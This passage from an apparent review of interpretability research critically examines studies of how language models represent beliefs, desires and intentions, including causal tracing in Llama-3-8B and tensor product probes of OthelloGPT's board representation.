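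The routing account may also explain why steering with the joint direction worked for Zhu and colleagues, if that direction partly acts as a signal to answer from the character's point of view. This is a guess, because their probes classified whole statements in longer stories, and nobody has tested the routers on those stories. The routers also provide no direct evidence about belief and distress, because every answer in the experiment was a property of an object.

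### Tracing belief, desire and intention

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, asked which layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represent belief, desire and intention. In their method, which they call causal tracing, one copy of the model reads a conversation. They insert its activations from one layer into a second copy, which answers a question about a speaker's mental state. High accuracy means that the second copy can use those activations to answer.

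The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3-8B about the persuader in persuasive conversations.

| Source layer | Belief | Desire | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| 2 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| 4 | 59.6 | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| 6 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 43.4 |
| 10 | 42.6 | 49.7 | 20.8 |
| 24 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 4.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. They also see a progression from belief at layer 2 to desire at layer 4 and intention at layer 6, which they compare with human cognitive development. The evidence for this order is very weak. Each peak is about 1 point above the next-highest value in its column. The standard error of each percentage would also be about 1 point, even if it were based on all 2,222 test items. For the other speaker in the same conversations, all three peaks are at layer 0.

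The early peaks probably occur because activations from layer 0 still contain most of the original text, so the second copy can in effect read the conversation and work out the answer itself. It may do badly with later activations because it can't interpret them, even if they still contain the information. When Li and colleagues trained the first copy to produce activations that the second could use, accuracy for one negotiator's desires at layer 24 rose from 2% to 51%, which fits this explanation.

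Despite its name, the method therefore measures what a second copy of the model can decode, and doesn't trace the steps the first copy would take to reach its own answer. It also doesn't test whether belief, desire and intention are separable. The peaks could differ because the questions differ in difficulty, and Li and colleagues did not check whether damaging one layer impairs performance on one mental state but not the others.

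### Many directions from fewer parts

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) gives the clearest example of many distinct directions built from shared parts. It studies OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can decode the whole board from the model's activations. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece or hold the opponent's, so the probes have 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

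Lee and colleagues replaced these with a probe that has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each of the three contents. A linear map $M$ turns the activation $h$ into a matrix, and the score for content $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\text{score}_{s,c}=r_s^\top\,M(h)\,f_c$$

This is still linear in $h$, so each pair of square and content has its own direction in activation space. But all 64 directions for the opponent's pieces now share the vector $f_c$, and the three directions for each square share $r_s$.

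With 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, the shared-parts probe was about 99% accurate and had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a standard method gave only 85% accuracy, so the reduction depends on the structure of squares and contents. The directions calculated from the shared parts were very similar to the independently trained ones. Editing the activations according to the shared parts changed the model's predicted moves almost exactly as the rules of the game required.

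The same construction could produce separate directions for Tom's belief, Mia's belief, Tom's distress and Mia's distress from two vectors for people and two for mental states. If $M$ preserves angles, the cosine between two such directions is a product:

$$\cos(r_1\otimes f_1,\;r_2\otimes f_2)=\cos(r_1,r_2)\,\cos(f_1,f_2)$$

Here $r\otimes f$ is the direction built from a person vector $r$ and a state vector $f$. If the person vectors for Tom and Mia are perpendicular, the directions for Tom's belief and Mia's belief are perpendicular too, even though both use the same belief vector. A researcher who measured only this angle might conclude that the model has a separate belief mechanism for each character.

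Lee and colleagues built separate square and content vectors into their probe, but they don't claim that OthelloGPT uses such vectors. With 64 numbers per square, the probe can reproduce the original 192 directions in another form. The study shows that distinct directions need not come from distinct modules, but it doesn't establish how the model computes the board. If the model uses a shared part for the opponent's pieces, damaging that part should make it misread those pieces on all 64 squares at once. Lee and colleagues changed the contents of chosen squares but did not run this test.
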